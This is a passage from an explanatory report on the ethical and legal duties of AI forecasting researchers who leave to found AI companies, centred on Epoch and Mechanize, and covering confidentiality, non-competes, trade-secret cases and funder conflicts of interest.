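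| She may take a new case of a familiar kind, even against a former client. | She may write training tasks for a living, even if she learned how by writing tests. |
| General knowledge of an organisation's policies and practices ordinarily doesn't disqualify her. | A general sense of which tests work doesn't disqualify her. |

The rule's official comments say, for example, that a lawyer who helped a client get environmental permits for a shopping centre may not later help neighbours oppose the centre's rezoning on environmental grounds, but may defend one of its tenants against eviction for unpaid rent. The comments also warn against making it unreasonably hard for lawyers to join new firms. Lawyers have thought about loyalty for much longer than AI forecasters have, and their rule draws roughly the same line as trade-secret law, protecting specific facts but mostly not general knowledge.

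General loyalty is also harder to justify for forecasters than for lawyers. A lawyer acts for her client and can refuse other clients whose interests conflict, but a forecaster collects information from people who want opposite things. One source may hope her information will slow AI down, while another hopes his will encourage investment. If the forecaster had to avoid acting against either of them, she could hardly publish anything. She can still keep promises to both about the information they gave her, because those promises don't conflict.

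### A duty that expires

Barnett had objected that no one owes past funders permanent agreement. A commenter on the EA Forum replied that critics didn't need to claim a permanent obligation. The commenter thought that in many situations society recognises a moral duty not to work for the other side for some time after accepting substantial help. This duty wouldn't need to appear in the terms of a grant. Governments apply the same idea to departing officials, partly because even the suspicion that someone is exploiting public service for private gain does damage.

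The commenter imagined a lawyer who wins a sought-after job at an environmental group called Treehuggers. The group pays and mentors her for several years, and she gains skill and a reputation. Then she moves directly to Big Timber, a logging company, for much more money. The commenter would call this shady and consider her something of a traitor and sellout to the environmental movement.

Most people probably share some of that reaction, but professional rules would allow her move. Under Minnesota's rule, she couldn't take the logging company's side in a dispute she had handled for Treehuggers, or use Treehuggers' confidential strategy, but she could ordinarily defend Big Timber in a new dispute about a different forest. Her move seems shady because of the combination of her sudden change of side, the money, and the help she accepted from people who assumed she shared their cause.

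The Treehuggers analogy only partly fits Epoch. The founders of Mechanize gained skill and reputation at Epoch, and they moved directly to a business that could make them rich. But Treehuggers takes one side in a conflict, whereas Epoch was closer to a forestry survey, whose maps both loggers and conservationists use. Far fewer people would be surprised if a surveyor joined a timber company. The analogy fits better for anyone who reasonably took Epoch for a safety-focused group, as many donors and readers did. The commenter who invented Treehuggers wasn't convinced that the analogy applied, and would "probably acquit" Barnett.

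Others saw no debt. One thought Epoch's funders and founders had made a fair trade even though their values only partly overlapped, because the funders got research and the founders got pay, skills and reputation. Another compared the case to an employee leaving Coca-Cola for Pepsi for better pay. Coca-Cola might offer higher salaries in response, but it wouldn't conclude that it had hired a bad person. The comparison leaves out the critics' concern that the move makes the world more dangerous. It does show that changing employers isn't wrong in itself, so the critics need to point to a broken promise or a harm.

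Information goes stale, so a time limit makes sense. Minnesota's rule also reflects this. Suppose the harm that the hint in the earlier example could do halves every six months. If forecasters wait a year before joining a capabilities venture, the harm from misuse falls from 200 to 50 units, and the source can talk to anyone who is less than 20% likely to misuse the hint, up from 5%. After 18 months, the limit rises to 40%. A fairly short wait could restore a lot of candour without anyone having to detect how people use what they know.

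A waiting period is less effective against skill, which may hardly fade in a year. The market also moves fast. Mechanize was reported to be in talks with Google only sixteen months after its launch, so a year's delay might have deprived its founders of much of their opportunity. People who want to slow AI would consider that an advantage, but good candidates who don't share that aim would want compensation or would work elsewhere.

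A waiting period is fair only if the group announces it before people join. The founders of Mechanize had no known agreement with Epoch to wait, and general social disapproval of switching sides doesn't establish how long a wait should be. Critics may propose a one-year wait for future staff, but they can't reasonably blame the founders for breaking a rule nobody had written.

### The appearance of impropriety

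The commenter who proposed the time limit also suggested a lower standard of proof. Critics could argue that the move looked improper without showing that the founders had misused anything. If someone's old job and new business were close enough, people could presume an appearance of impropriety until that person gave them reason not to. This would help the critics, because it is hard to show what someone did with knowledge. Epoch's pilot benchmarks were probably close enough to Mechanize's business to meet this standard.

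Lawyers have used this standard, and many have come to dislike it. According to Thompson Hine's *Appearance of impropriety is now dead in Kentucky*, the American model rule for former clients had an official comment criticising the standard until 2003. According to the comment, the standard could cover any new client who made a former client anxious, and disqualification would become "little more than a question of subjective judgment by the former client". Kentucky's courts kept using the standard but later abandoned it. The Arkansas Supreme Court published a proposal to keep discussing it in the comments to the state's rules.

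The same problem would arise on a forum. People who fear AI are so anxious about capabilities ventures that almost any job at one would look improper to them. People who welcome AI could say the same of a forecaster who joined a campaign for a pause. An appearance of impropriety is also hard to rebut when people suspect someone of using insight, because no document can prove what she didn't think about.

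The standard does less harm if it leads to questions rather than punishment. A close fit between two jobs is a good reason to ask a founder what she worked on, when she began planning the company, and which of her old projects it will avoid. She can answer these questions with facts. The appearance alone doesn't justify calling her a traitor, and the commenter who suggested the standard also thought that word was badly chosen.

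### What betrayal would require

One defender of Barnett consulted the Oxford English Dictionary, which defines a sell-out as a betrayal of one's principles for reasons of expedience, and a traitor as someone who betrays a person, cause or principle. Barnett seemed to be acting on his principles. Another defender noted that Barnett had argued publicly against slowing AI down for at least two and a half years, so he couldn't be disloyal to a cause he had openly rejected.

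People still disagree about how consistent the founders' views have been. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, a page of short posts on LessWrong, one person thought the founders had held similar views well before they started Mechanize, so the company couldn't be the reason for them. Someone replied that Barnett, in a comment written two years earlier, had predicted much the same future but judged it quite differently. Even if he did change his mind, that isn't in itself a betrayal, and researchers paid to study AI ought to change their minds sometimes. Pretending to hold the old view to keep a job or a source's confidence would be different.

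Someone on the forum worried that the defenders had set the bar so high that nobody could ever be a sellout or a traitor, and asked for examples. One person answered with the example of a forecaster who hides data, or agrees not to publish a report, in return for a job at an AI company, but thought that only humanity as a whole could have a traitor. Another replied that smaller groups need the concept too, because scientists, for instance, can't work together without some trust. The person who had given the forecaster example then described a researcher who is consulted about a colleague's results and publishes them as his own. The colleague might say he had been "betrayed", but that person considered this a much weaker word than "traitor".

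All of these examples involve someone who invites others to rely on him and then knowingly deceives them or breaks his word. Nobody has shown that the founders of Mechanize did this. The question is a little harder for Besiroglu than for Barnett, because Besiroglu helped start Epoch and present it to donors. One critic thought that Epoch's founders had either misrepresented themselves or hired carelessly, and blamed Besiroglu more than Barnett. To call that betrayal, the critic would need evidence that Besiroglu already wanted to speed up AI when he asked for the money and hid this from people who cared, and the public record contains no such evidence.

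Leaving to found a company can damage trust without being a betrayal. A source could reasonably become more cautious after April 2025 even if every founder kept every promise. But the damage alone doesn't show that the founders had a duty to prevent it.

### Which duties hold up

The duty to protect specific confidences answers all four objections. People of any opinion can accept it, so it doesn't create a bubble. It is sometimes enforceable, because a source can say what she told someone and when. It applies equally to people who want to speed AI up and people who want to slow it down, and an exception for warnings about serious danger allows whistleblowing. To protect sources properly, it has to forbid using a confidence as well as repeating it, but it wouldn't have stopped anyone from founding Mechanize.

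A general rule of loyalty to one's informants fails, mainly because of the OpenAI example and because a forecaster's informants want incompatible things. A waiting period can work if a group sets it in advance, limits it to closely related work and accepts that some good people won't apply. It makes the most sense for staff who regularly hear secrets from outside the group, and the least for an analyst who works with published data.

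The LessWrong discussion also included a remark that could develop into another norm. One participant said that an applicant is entitled to tell a forecasting group that she might use what she learns to start an AI company, and that the group is entitled not to hire her. The same openness would be useful after someone is hired. An employee who starts planning a capabilities venture could be expected to tell her employer, and then anyone who confides in her, before the next confidential conversation.

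Disclosing plans to start a company would preserve more of the shared good than having sources stay silent. Suppose one of ten forecasters is certain to misuse a hint and the other nine never would. A source who can't tell them apart and accepts at most a 5% risk will talk to none of them, because the risk with each is 10%. If the one with other plans says so, she can talk to the other nine and gain 90 units. Some people would conceal their plans, but a company leaves dated evidence of its beginnings, such as registration papers and messages to investors. Colleagues could later use this evidence to check when someone started planning, whereas they would have no similar way to check whether that person had used an idea.

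## What employment and trade-secret law can enforce, 2024 to 2026

People who objected to Mechanize on the two forums could do little more than criticize it. A court can order a former employee to hand over a laptop, and occasionally bar them from taking a job, but only if they have probably broken a valid contract or misused a trade secret. A non-compete clause would delay a capabilities venture more than any other contract term, but California, where many AI companies have their headquarters, refuses to enforce such clauses.

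### Non-competes in California

Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that stops someone from practising a lawful profession, trade or business. The main exceptions cover people who sell a business or leave a partnership. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's Supreme Court rejected employers' argument that narrow restrictions should be enforceable, and voided a tax manager's promise not to work for certain clients of his old firm for 18 months. A clause that barred Ruth, the invented evaluator, from selling software-repair tasks for six months would almost certainly be void too.

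Two California laws that took effect in January 2024 bar employers from putting a non-compete in a contract or trying to enforce one, wherever the employee signed it, and let the employee sue for damages and legal fees. Courts in other states don't have to apply these laws. Michael Hermalyn, an executive at the betting company DraftKings, had signed a one-year non-compete under Massachusetts law before he moved to California to work for a rival. In September 2024 a federal appeals court in Boston upheld an order that kept him from competing anywhere in the United States. So a group in a state that enforces non-competes might win against a founder who moves to San Francisco, if it sues in its own state.

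California's ban on noncompete agreements applies only after someone leaves. While she is employed, a researcher owes her employer loyalty, and her contract can forbid her to run a competing business. A group could therefore require staff who start a company to leave on the day they launch it. Two of Mechanize's founders stayed at Epoch for about a month after launching theirs.

### Other American states

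In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, issued a rule banning almost all non-competes. A federal judge in Texas struck it down that August, before it took effect. In September 2025, according to the FTC, its commissioners voted 3–1 to drop their appeals. In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), the FTC's chairman called the rule's illegality "patently obvious" but agreed that some employers abuse non-competes and promised to sue them one by one. The FTC's *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026) removed the text from the federal regulations in February 2026. Neither the rule nor its removal affected safety nonprofits much, because the FTC's powers mostly cover for-profit organisations.

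State law therefore still decides whether a non-compete is enforceable, and most states enforce one only if it is reasonable. A New York case shows how hard it can be to write a reasonable one for AI work. Palantir, which sells data-analysis and AI software, sued three former employees who had joined a startup called Percepta. Two of them, Radha Jain and Joanna Cohen, had promised not to do the same jobs for any "similar" business for a year. In his *Opinion and Order*, Judge J. Paul Oetken applied New York's three-part test, under which a non-compete may go no further than the employer's legitimate interest requires, may not cause the employee undue hardship, and may not harm the public.

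The judge did not object to the length of the restriction or its worldwide reach, since Palantir has customers all over the world. But Palantir works in so many industries that its own representative couldn't name one in which it had no client, and nearly every AI company was similar to it in some way. When the judge asked which jobs the two former employees could have taken at Percepta, Palantir could suggest only janitor and chief operating officer. In February 2026 he found that the clause was probably unenforceable. The lawsuit still delayed the two, because they had agreed the previous November not to work for Percepta until he ruled.

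A forecasting group could write a narrower clause, such as a promise not to sell tasks modelled on a benchmark that the employee worked on in her last two years. Oetken contrasted Palantir's clause with one from an earlier IBM case, which applied only to competitors of the divisions where the employee had recently worked. But any clause has to protect an interest that the courts recognise. In New York, the recognised interests are trade secrets, business goodwill, and protection from the special harm of losing an employee whose services are unique. A safety-focused group's real concern might be that the new company will make AI more dangerous, but preventing that is not a recognised interest. The group would have to argue about trade secrets instead, and it would have few if it publishes nearly everything.

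Palantir had more success with a clause against recruiting its staff. Hirsh Jain, the third defendant, had become Percepta's chief executive, and he and Radha Jain had exchanged messages about which Palantir engineers they could "poach". The judge barred him from recruiting Palantir employees for 12 months and her for 24. Such a clause wouldn't prevent someone from founding a company, but it could make it harder to bring a team. More than ten Mechanize engineers, for example, followed Besiroglu to Google. These clauses are much less useful in California, where an appeals court voided a similar one in 2018.

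### Britain

English courts will enforce a non-compete only if it goes no further than reasonably necessary to protect the employer's legitimate business interests, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025). About five million workers have a non-compete. The Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) asked for views on options for changing the law, including a three-month limit on the clauses.

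On 9 October 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that the government would legislate on non-compete clauses. He said some companies had gone "too far", according to James (2026) in *Non-compete clauses which ‘trap’ workers to be prevented under new law*. It isn't clear how strict the law will be. Tech.eu's *UK to ban non-compete clauses, marking boon for startup and scaleups* (2026) called it a ban, while Littler's *UK Government Promises Reform of Non-Compete Clauses* described a plan to restrict them. The Budget soon afterwards gave employers little clarity, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*. Until Parliament passes a law, the existing test applies.

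In *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, Ward-Brennan (2026) expects employers to turn to gardening leave, where they keep paying someone through her notice period but give her no work. She is still an employee, so she can't start at a rival. The technology campaigners who asked for the reform also complained about long notice periods, so the government may come under pressure to limit those too.

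Gardening leave is fairer than a non-compete because the employee gets paid, but a nonprofit may not be able to afford it. Six months' leave for someone on £100,000 a year costs £50,000 in salary alone. If three people on that salary leave to found a company, as Mechanize's three founders did, the group pays £150,000 and only delays them.

### What non-competes do to people's careers

The best-known evidence on non-competes comes from Michigan, where the legislature rewrote the state's competition law in 1985 and, apparently without meaning to, repealed an old ban on enforcing them. Employers and workers didn't expect the change, so it resembles an experiment. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patent records to track inventors' moves between employers. It compared the change in Michigan with the change in other states that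 still refused to enforce non-competes, and allowed for upheavals in the car industry. Relative to those states, the rate at which Michigan's inventors changed jobs fell by about 8%. It fell further among inventors who worked in a narrow technical field or had skills specific to one firm.

If ten people would otherwise have left a forecasting group over several years, an 8% fall would mean roughly one fewer departure. The average includes inventors who had never signed a non-compete, though, so the effect on those who had signed was presumably larger. Enforcement also held back narrow specialists most, and evaluators are narrow specialists. But patent records show only moves between employers that file patents. They would not show someone leaving a nonprofit to start a company that keeps its methods secret, which is the move that worries people who fear AI.

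Starr, Prescott and Bishara surveyed 11,505 American workers and job-seekers for *Noncompete Agreements in the US Labor Force* (2021). About 18% had a non-compete at the time, and 38% had agreed to one at some point. The 18% figure is close to the FTC's estimate, which Ferguson cites, of one worker in five, or about 30 million people. Only a tenth of those with a non-compete had negotiated over it, and about a third first saw it after accepting the job.

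Non-competes were also common in states that don't enforce them. In a related study, the same researchers found that people with unenforceable non-competes often cited the clause as a reason for turning down a competitor's offer. OpenAI's exit agreement had a similar effect on some former staff, who kept quiet although its terms were probably unenforceable. A safety group could in theory use unenforceable non-competes to frighten its staff, but this has been illegal in California since 2024. It would also make little sense for a group that needs its researchers to be candid.

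Neither study was about small nonprofits. The survey suggests that a non-compete would discourage some people from leaving even if the group never went to court. It can't show how many good candidates would refuse to sign one, and a group that pays less than industry has more reason than most employers to worry about losing them.

### The tests for a trade secret

A group without a non-compete can still sue over trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court if the claim meets several tests.

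Federal trade-secret law requires the secret to relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. A group that sells evaluations to AI companies could probably meet this condition, but it is less clear whether a group that gives all its work away could. Nearly every state has a similar law without this requirement.

The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. Passwords, a short list of people with access and signed NDAs all count. A defendant would look for lapses. For example, Epoch sent its withheld Tier 4 problems to an outside company, OpenAI, when it typed them into the ChatGPT website, and a lawyer could argue that this was careless. Epoch's answer would depend on what OpenAI had promised to do with the text.

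The information must also have economic value because other people don't know it. This is the hard test for a nonprofit, but the Act accepts value that is "actual or potential", and the owner need not sell the information as long as someone else could profit from it. Ruth's 150 withheld repair tasks would probably pass this test.

Two cases about the Church of Scientology suggest how a safety group should argue that its withheld tasks are trade secrets. In 1986 a federal appeals court, applying California law, refused to treat the church's scriptures as trade secrets because the church had claimed only spiritual value for them. In 1995 a federal judge in California was more sympathetic because the church charged its members for access to its secret materials. A safety group that told a judge its tasks were valuable because they protected humanity would be repeating the argument that failed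 in 1986, so it should bring evidence of what a developer would pay for them.

An unpublished forecast is a weaker candidate for trade-secret protection. An investor might pay well to learn a month early that a group expects a certain kind of model to be able to do a week's office work by next spring, but that value disappears once the group publishes. If the forecast rests on public data, anyone can also work it out independently, which the Act allows. Unpublished results that nobody else could easily obtain, such as measurements of how much different training methods help, are more likely to qualify.

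Published work can't be a trade secret. Once anyone can read a chart or a test question, its owner gains nothing from secrecy, and a later change of policy can't make it secret again. A collection of public facts may still be a trade secret if nobody else has combined them in that way, but forecasting groups usually publish the collection too. So trade-secret law doesn't protect Epoch's public data on AI training, however much work went into them.

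Only someone who owns a trade secret or holds a licence to it can sue under the Act. OpenAI owned FrontierMath's original 300 problems, so if a departing Epoch employee had copied them, OpenAI would have been the obvious party to bring a case.

Finally, the defendant must have acquired the secret by improper means, such as theft or getting someone to break a promise of secrecy, or have disclosed or used it without consent when he knew, or should have known, that he had a duty not to. A plaintiff who wins can get a court order stopping the misuse and recover its losses and the defendant's profits from the secret. If the defendant acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can also award up to twice that amount in extra damages. The Act protects someone who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law, so an evaluator could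 report her employer's suspected lawbreaking this way without facing a trade-secret suit for it.

### Inevitable disclosure

These tests concern secrets that someone has taken, revealed or used. Under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, some courts will also act when an employee seems honest but her new job is so close to the old one that she couldn't do it without drawing on her former employer's secrets. In the best-known case, from 1995, a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo manager out of his new job at Quaker, which made the rival drink Gatorade, for about five months. He knew PepsiCo's pricing and marketing plans for the coming year, and the court thought he could hardly plan Quaker's without thinking of them.

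The inevitable disclosure doctrine comes closest to what the critics of Mechanize wanted, because it applies to knowledge in someone's head. California rejects it. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a manager who sold locks to Home Depot had moved to a competing lock maker, and his old employer asked a court to keep him out of the job. The California Court of Appeal refused, reasoning that the doctrine would in effect impose a non-compete after the fact on an employee who had never agreed to one.

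In New York, a company that relies on the doctrine must show that the new position is "nearly identical" to the old one, and Oetken thought Palantir would find this hard. Ruth's old nonprofit would find it even harder, because she used to grade models and now sells tasks to the companies that train them. The jobs require many of the same skills but are not identical, and she could do the new one without looking at the withheld tasks. The federal Act also forbids judges to restrict someone's job merely because of what she knows.

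### xAI against Xuechen Li

Li was one of the first engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. He sold about $7 million of xAI shares and left three days later, in the summer of 2025, intending to join OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI alleged that he had since admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had taken secrets about its Grok models and tried to hide it. In its *Complaint* (2025), xAI accused him of breaking both his confidentiality agreement and trade-secret law.

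On 2 September, five days after xAI sued, Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary order. *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) gave Li three business days to hand over his devices and the passwords to his accounts, so that experts could find and delete xAI's files. He also had to list every place he had kept them. Until xAI confirmed that all its files were gone, he could not work on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, or discuss the subject with OpenAI's staff.

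For an AI researcher, that amounted to a ban on taking the job. A Californian judge had imposed a restriction that a Californian employer could not have put in a contract. Once xAI confirmed that the files were gone, Li would be free to start, with everything he had learned in about a year and a half still in his head. The order was an initial measure to protect xAI while the case went on, and it would expire on 7 October 2025 unless the judge extended it. It didn't decide whether Li had broken the law.

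A safety group could ask for the same kind of order against someone who copied its test questions, and might well get it within days if it could show what they had taken. Someone who left with only their experience would have nothing that a judge could order them to delete.

### xAI against OpenAI

In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI had hired xAI's engineers to get source code and other secrets. Judge Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026. xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at about the same time, but it had alleged no misconduct by OpenAI itself. Lin wrote that xAI gave no facts to show that OpenAI had induced anyone to steal, or that the former employees "used any stolen trade secrets once employed by OpenAI" (quoted in North Carolina Lawyers Weekly, 2026).

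xAI tried again, adding that OpenAI had encouraged a new employee to talk about his work at xAI. On 15 June Lin dismissed this version too, and did not let xAI amend it again. Asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, she held, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). At most, xAI had described a company that passively received information, which doesn't break the Act. In July xAI gave notice that it would appeal, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, reports.

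If this ruling survives the appeal, a safety group will find it hard to sue a large company that hires one of its researchers. Even if an interviewer at the company asked her which evaluations had worked best, her answer alone wouldn't make the company liable. The group would have a better case against a startup she founded. Unlike OpenAI, which could say it didn't know what its new engineer had brought, Ruth's company can't claim not to know what its founder knows.

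Even then the group would have to prove that the startup used the secret. According to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, how xAI could prove this would have been among the hardest questions in the OpenAI case, had it continued. A stolen test question can't be picked out of a model's parameters the way a stolen part design can be seen in a finished machine, and a stolen idea about training may leave no trace outside the developer's internal records. California now requires developers to publish documentation about the data behind their generative models, and according to Chambers, a court refused xAI's request for a preliminary injunction against that law. But general documentation about huge datasets is unlikely to mention 150 repair tasks.

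### Companies that sell training data

Mechanize's industry has had similar disputes. In September 2025 Scale AI, which supplies labelled training data, sued a smaller competitor, Mercor, and Eugene Ling, a former manager who had joined Mercor the month before. Scale alleged that Ling had copied more than 100 documents to a personal Google Drive while he was talking to Mercor, according to Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025). Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) reports that many of the documents covered strategy for Scale's customers, including plans for one large account. These are only allegations, but they suggest that a supplier of training data may care as much about who is buying, and what they want next, as about the data itself. An evaluator who works closely with several AI companies can learn similar things about their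 plans.

In April 2026, a federal judge in California went further in another case, between two data-labelling companies. One had interviewed and eventually hired the other's employee, allegedly obtaining confidential information in the process. Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026) reports that the judge ordered the defendants not to use, disclose or destroy that information. So a hiring company can face a court order when the evidence against it is stronger than xAI's was against OpenAI.

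Court orders can also cover AI tools built with disputed information. In *Capconvert v. Brown*, a company accused a former employee and his new business of taking its secrets, and a judge temporarily barred them from using its information or any AI tools built with it. The defendants kept running AI agents that had been developed with reference to that information or still had access to it. In July 2026 a magistrate judge found that this violated the order, according to Faegre Drinker's *Defendants’ AI Agent’s Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026). By the same logic, if Ruth had used the withheld tasks to build an agent that writes new ones, a court could order her to switch off the agent as well as delete the tasks.

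### What a small group can afford

Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* finds that AI companies are turning to trade-secret suits because they compete fiercely for engineers and have few other ways to protect their technology. Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets in July 2026. Four days later, OpenAI asked the court in xAI's earlier suit to make xAI pay its legal costs, which came to more than $1 million even though the case never reached trial. The federal Act lets a judge make a party that sued in bad faith pay the winner's legal fees. A nonprofit with a reasonable claim has little reason to fear such an order, but its own legal fees could still take up a large part of a year's budget.

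A research group could spend much less by asking only for its files back, but it would have to know that they had been taken. Palantir won its order protecting confidential information because it could show what Cohen had done in her last days there. She had set off an automatic alert by sending documents to herself. Access records showed that she had opened 62 confidential sales documents in the three days around her resignation, more than in the previous four months, and she couldn't explain why she needed them. A research group that keeps its withheld tasks in a shared folder, with no record of who opens it, would have no comparable evidence.

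## Funders, employers and later ventures, 2024 to 2026

A funder can influence a research group without going to court, by refusing the next grant. It can also set terms before it pays, but those terms bind the organisation that signs the grant agreement, not its staff. If Epoch had promised Open Philanthropy never to sell training tasks, Besiroglu could still have sold them after he left, unless his own contract with Epoch included the same promise and a court was willing to enforce it.

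### What a grant can require

A general support grant lets a group spend the money as it thinks best, while a project grant restricts it to specified work. A project grant gives the group less room to move away from its original purpose, but the funder has to guess which projects will be useful and which will mostly help AI developers.

One critic of Mechanize blamed Open Philanthropy for guessing badly. The critic first suggested that Open Philanthropy had funded Mechanize, but withdrew this when another reader objected. The critic still thought the funder was "a little on the hook" for supporting groups that find tasks at which people beat AI and turn them into benchmarks, because developers then train their models to do better on them. The critic's example, FrontierMath, is a poor one because OpenAI commissioned it, but the general point is reasonable. A funder could act on it by asking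 whether an AI developer would pay for what a project produces. Developers would have little reason to pay for a table of the computing power behind published models, but they would pay for several hundred automatically graded software tasks. They would also pay for many tests that regulators need, so the answer should affect how a group stores and shares its work rather than whether it gets the grant. For example, the group could publish the scores and keep the tasks private.

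### Offering the money back

Epoch raised money in 2023 to last until September 2025, so it may have been spending donations from people who feared AI after its director had come to want faster progress. Everything it told donors could have been true when they gave but out of date by the time it spent the money. A commenter on the EA Forum asked whether a group in that position should offer to return the remaining money or pass it to another group. The commenter's test was whether the donors would have funded such a long period if they had known that the group's views would change. The commenter didn't know what Epoch had told its donors and did not say that it owed them anything.

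The argument is strongest for campaign groups. A progressive organisation that becomes moderate, for example, generally shouldn't use progressives' donations to promote its new position. Epoch's change was smaller, as the commenter acknowledged, and its donors arguably got the forecasts and data they had paid for.

Suppose a donor gives a forecasting group $3 million for 30 months, and the group spends it evenly. After 18 months, with $1.2 million left, the director announces that she now wants AI to advance faster. If the group returns the remaining money, it has to dismiss researchers whose work hasn't changed, including any who disagree with her. If the donor had paid in six-month instalments, the group would never have held more than $600,000 of unspent money. But short grants make it hard to hire good people, and they give funders a lot of power over groups that are supposed to be independent.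 People in the effective altruism movement had discussed these drawbacks at length after FTX collapsed. The commenter thought they might matter less in AI than in, say, malaria work, because AI moves so fast that a group is more likely to change direction before its money runs out.

A refund rule could also discourage honesty. A director would lose $1.2 million if she announced that she had changed her mind, but not if she kept quiet. Sevilla already found it time-consuming to announce each change in his views, and few people in his position would do so if they might lose their budget. A better rule, written into the grant agreement, would require the group to offer repayment when its work changes, such as when it starts selling data to AI developers. Outsiders can see what a group sells, and its staff could change their views without putting the grant at risk.

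Even a rule about work would be hard to apply consistently. One commenter asked whether 80,000 Hours, the careers charity, should also refund its donors, since it had shifted its focus to AI. A donor who wanted it to help people into global health careers has at least as good a complaint as Epoch's donors, unless the charity's main funder wanted the change. Another commenter put much of the responsibility on funders, who could have asked Epoch's staff what they believed or demanded some guarantee. Barnett's opinions were easy to find. That criticism is fair to a large foundation with professional staff, but less fair to someone who gives a few hundred dollars after reading a forum post.

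None of this would have recovered anything from Mechanize, because Epoch had already paid Mechanize's founders their salaries for work they did before they left.

### Karnofsky leaves Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy also had a conflict of interest. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to build it and oversaw its grantmaking for years, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. In 2024 he left to become a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and publicly explained why. He wanted to get away from the power that comes with philanthropy. He also thought Open Philanthropy would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its funding decisions, especially given his marriage. He no longer had much to do with grants, but people were confused about this, which he considered "a significant problem".

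A researcher who hopes for a grant may be reluctant to criticise Anthropic if she thinks Karnofsky, its president's husband, will read her application, even if he never sees it. His departure from Open Philanthropy made this misunderstanding less likely, though he stayed on its board, at least for the time being. He also continued the work he had been doing for over a year, helping to design a framework under which AI companies look for early signs of dangerous capabilities and promise to have protections ready in time, or else pause. Any such framework would apply to Anthropic, so he still had a conflict of interest at Carnegie, but readers there knew about it and could judge his proposals accordingly.

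A stricter rule would have removed Karnofsky from the board or excluded him from its discussions of AI. Recusal is awkward in this field because nearly every grant for AI safety affects Anthropic a little, by criticising it, training its future staff or influencing the laws it must follow. A conflict over shares is simpler to resolve because the person can sell them. A conflict through marriage can be managed only by disclosure and distance from the decision, and Karnofsky used both. Disclosure works well for a conflict like his, where the facts are public, but much less well for those in earlier cases, where nobody else could see what the person knew.

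### Carlsmith publishes his terms

Joe Carlsmith also left Open Philanthropy publicly. He joined in 2019 and came to lead a team studying how soon transformative AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help write the document that describes how its model Claude should behave. Under his agreement with the company, described in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also planned to keep the company's communications staff informally updated.

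Carlsmith spent some time settling these terms before he accepted the job, and wrote that he would see it as a strong reason to leave if they failed to protect his public writing. He intended to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably resign or bear a fall in the value of his Anthropic shares. These are promises about his own conduct, and he admitted that informal pressure could still affect what he wrote, which outsiders would be unable to detect. But readers know what he may and may not say, which they could not know about people who had signed OpenAI's secret exit agreements.

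### Choosing people

An employer can try to avoid such departures by hiring people who share its aims, but this risks creating the intellectual bubble that Epoch's defenders warned about. It is also hard to screen applicants for their aims. MATS, a fellowship that trains people for AI safety research, had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 programme and made about 120 offers. According to MATS, applicants first described their background, experience and motivation. Language models then scored those who passed this stage. For experimental research, research skills counted for half of the score, technical execution for 35% and soft skills for 15%. Machine-learning engineering made up half of the technical part. Roughly the top 600 then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them.

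That formula gives no separate weight to what applicants plan to do afterwards. Two equally skilled people could get the same score even if one hopes to work on safety and the other would happily join a capabilities venture, though a mentor might notice the difference later. A company like Mechanize would probably want many of the same abilities, so a programme that selects well for skill also selects people such companies would like to hire.

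Scoring applicants on their motives might not help, because anyone who wants a place can write what the assessors hope to read about AI's dangers. Public writing is better evidence. Barnett had argued openly against slowing AI down, so an employer who wanted to avoid hiring someone with his views could have found them in an afternoon of reading, though one who wanted a range of forecasts had a good reason to hire him anyway.

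Such an employer could still limit what one person can commit the group to. Epoch's trouble over FrontierMath came from its contract with OpenAI and from what it failed to tell contributors, not from anyone's forecast. Requiring two senior people with different views to approve every deal with an AI company would address that problem without excluding sceptics from research or leadership, though it would do little to stop them from leaving.

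### Which jobs to advertise

Career advisers influence people before they apply for jobs. In 2023, 80,000 Hours told readers that a leading AI company was a good place to build "career capital", meaning skills, credentials and contacts that help in later jobs. In early 2024, one of its staff wrote that the best step for some readers was to work at such a company, even in a role unrelated to safety.

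That July, soon after the scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements, *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* accused OpenAI of being manipulative and reckless and of failing to take existential safety seriously. The post argued that charities shouldn't go out of their way to give such a company free resources. Its author also favored removing Anthropic's jobs, but thought the case for that was less clear.

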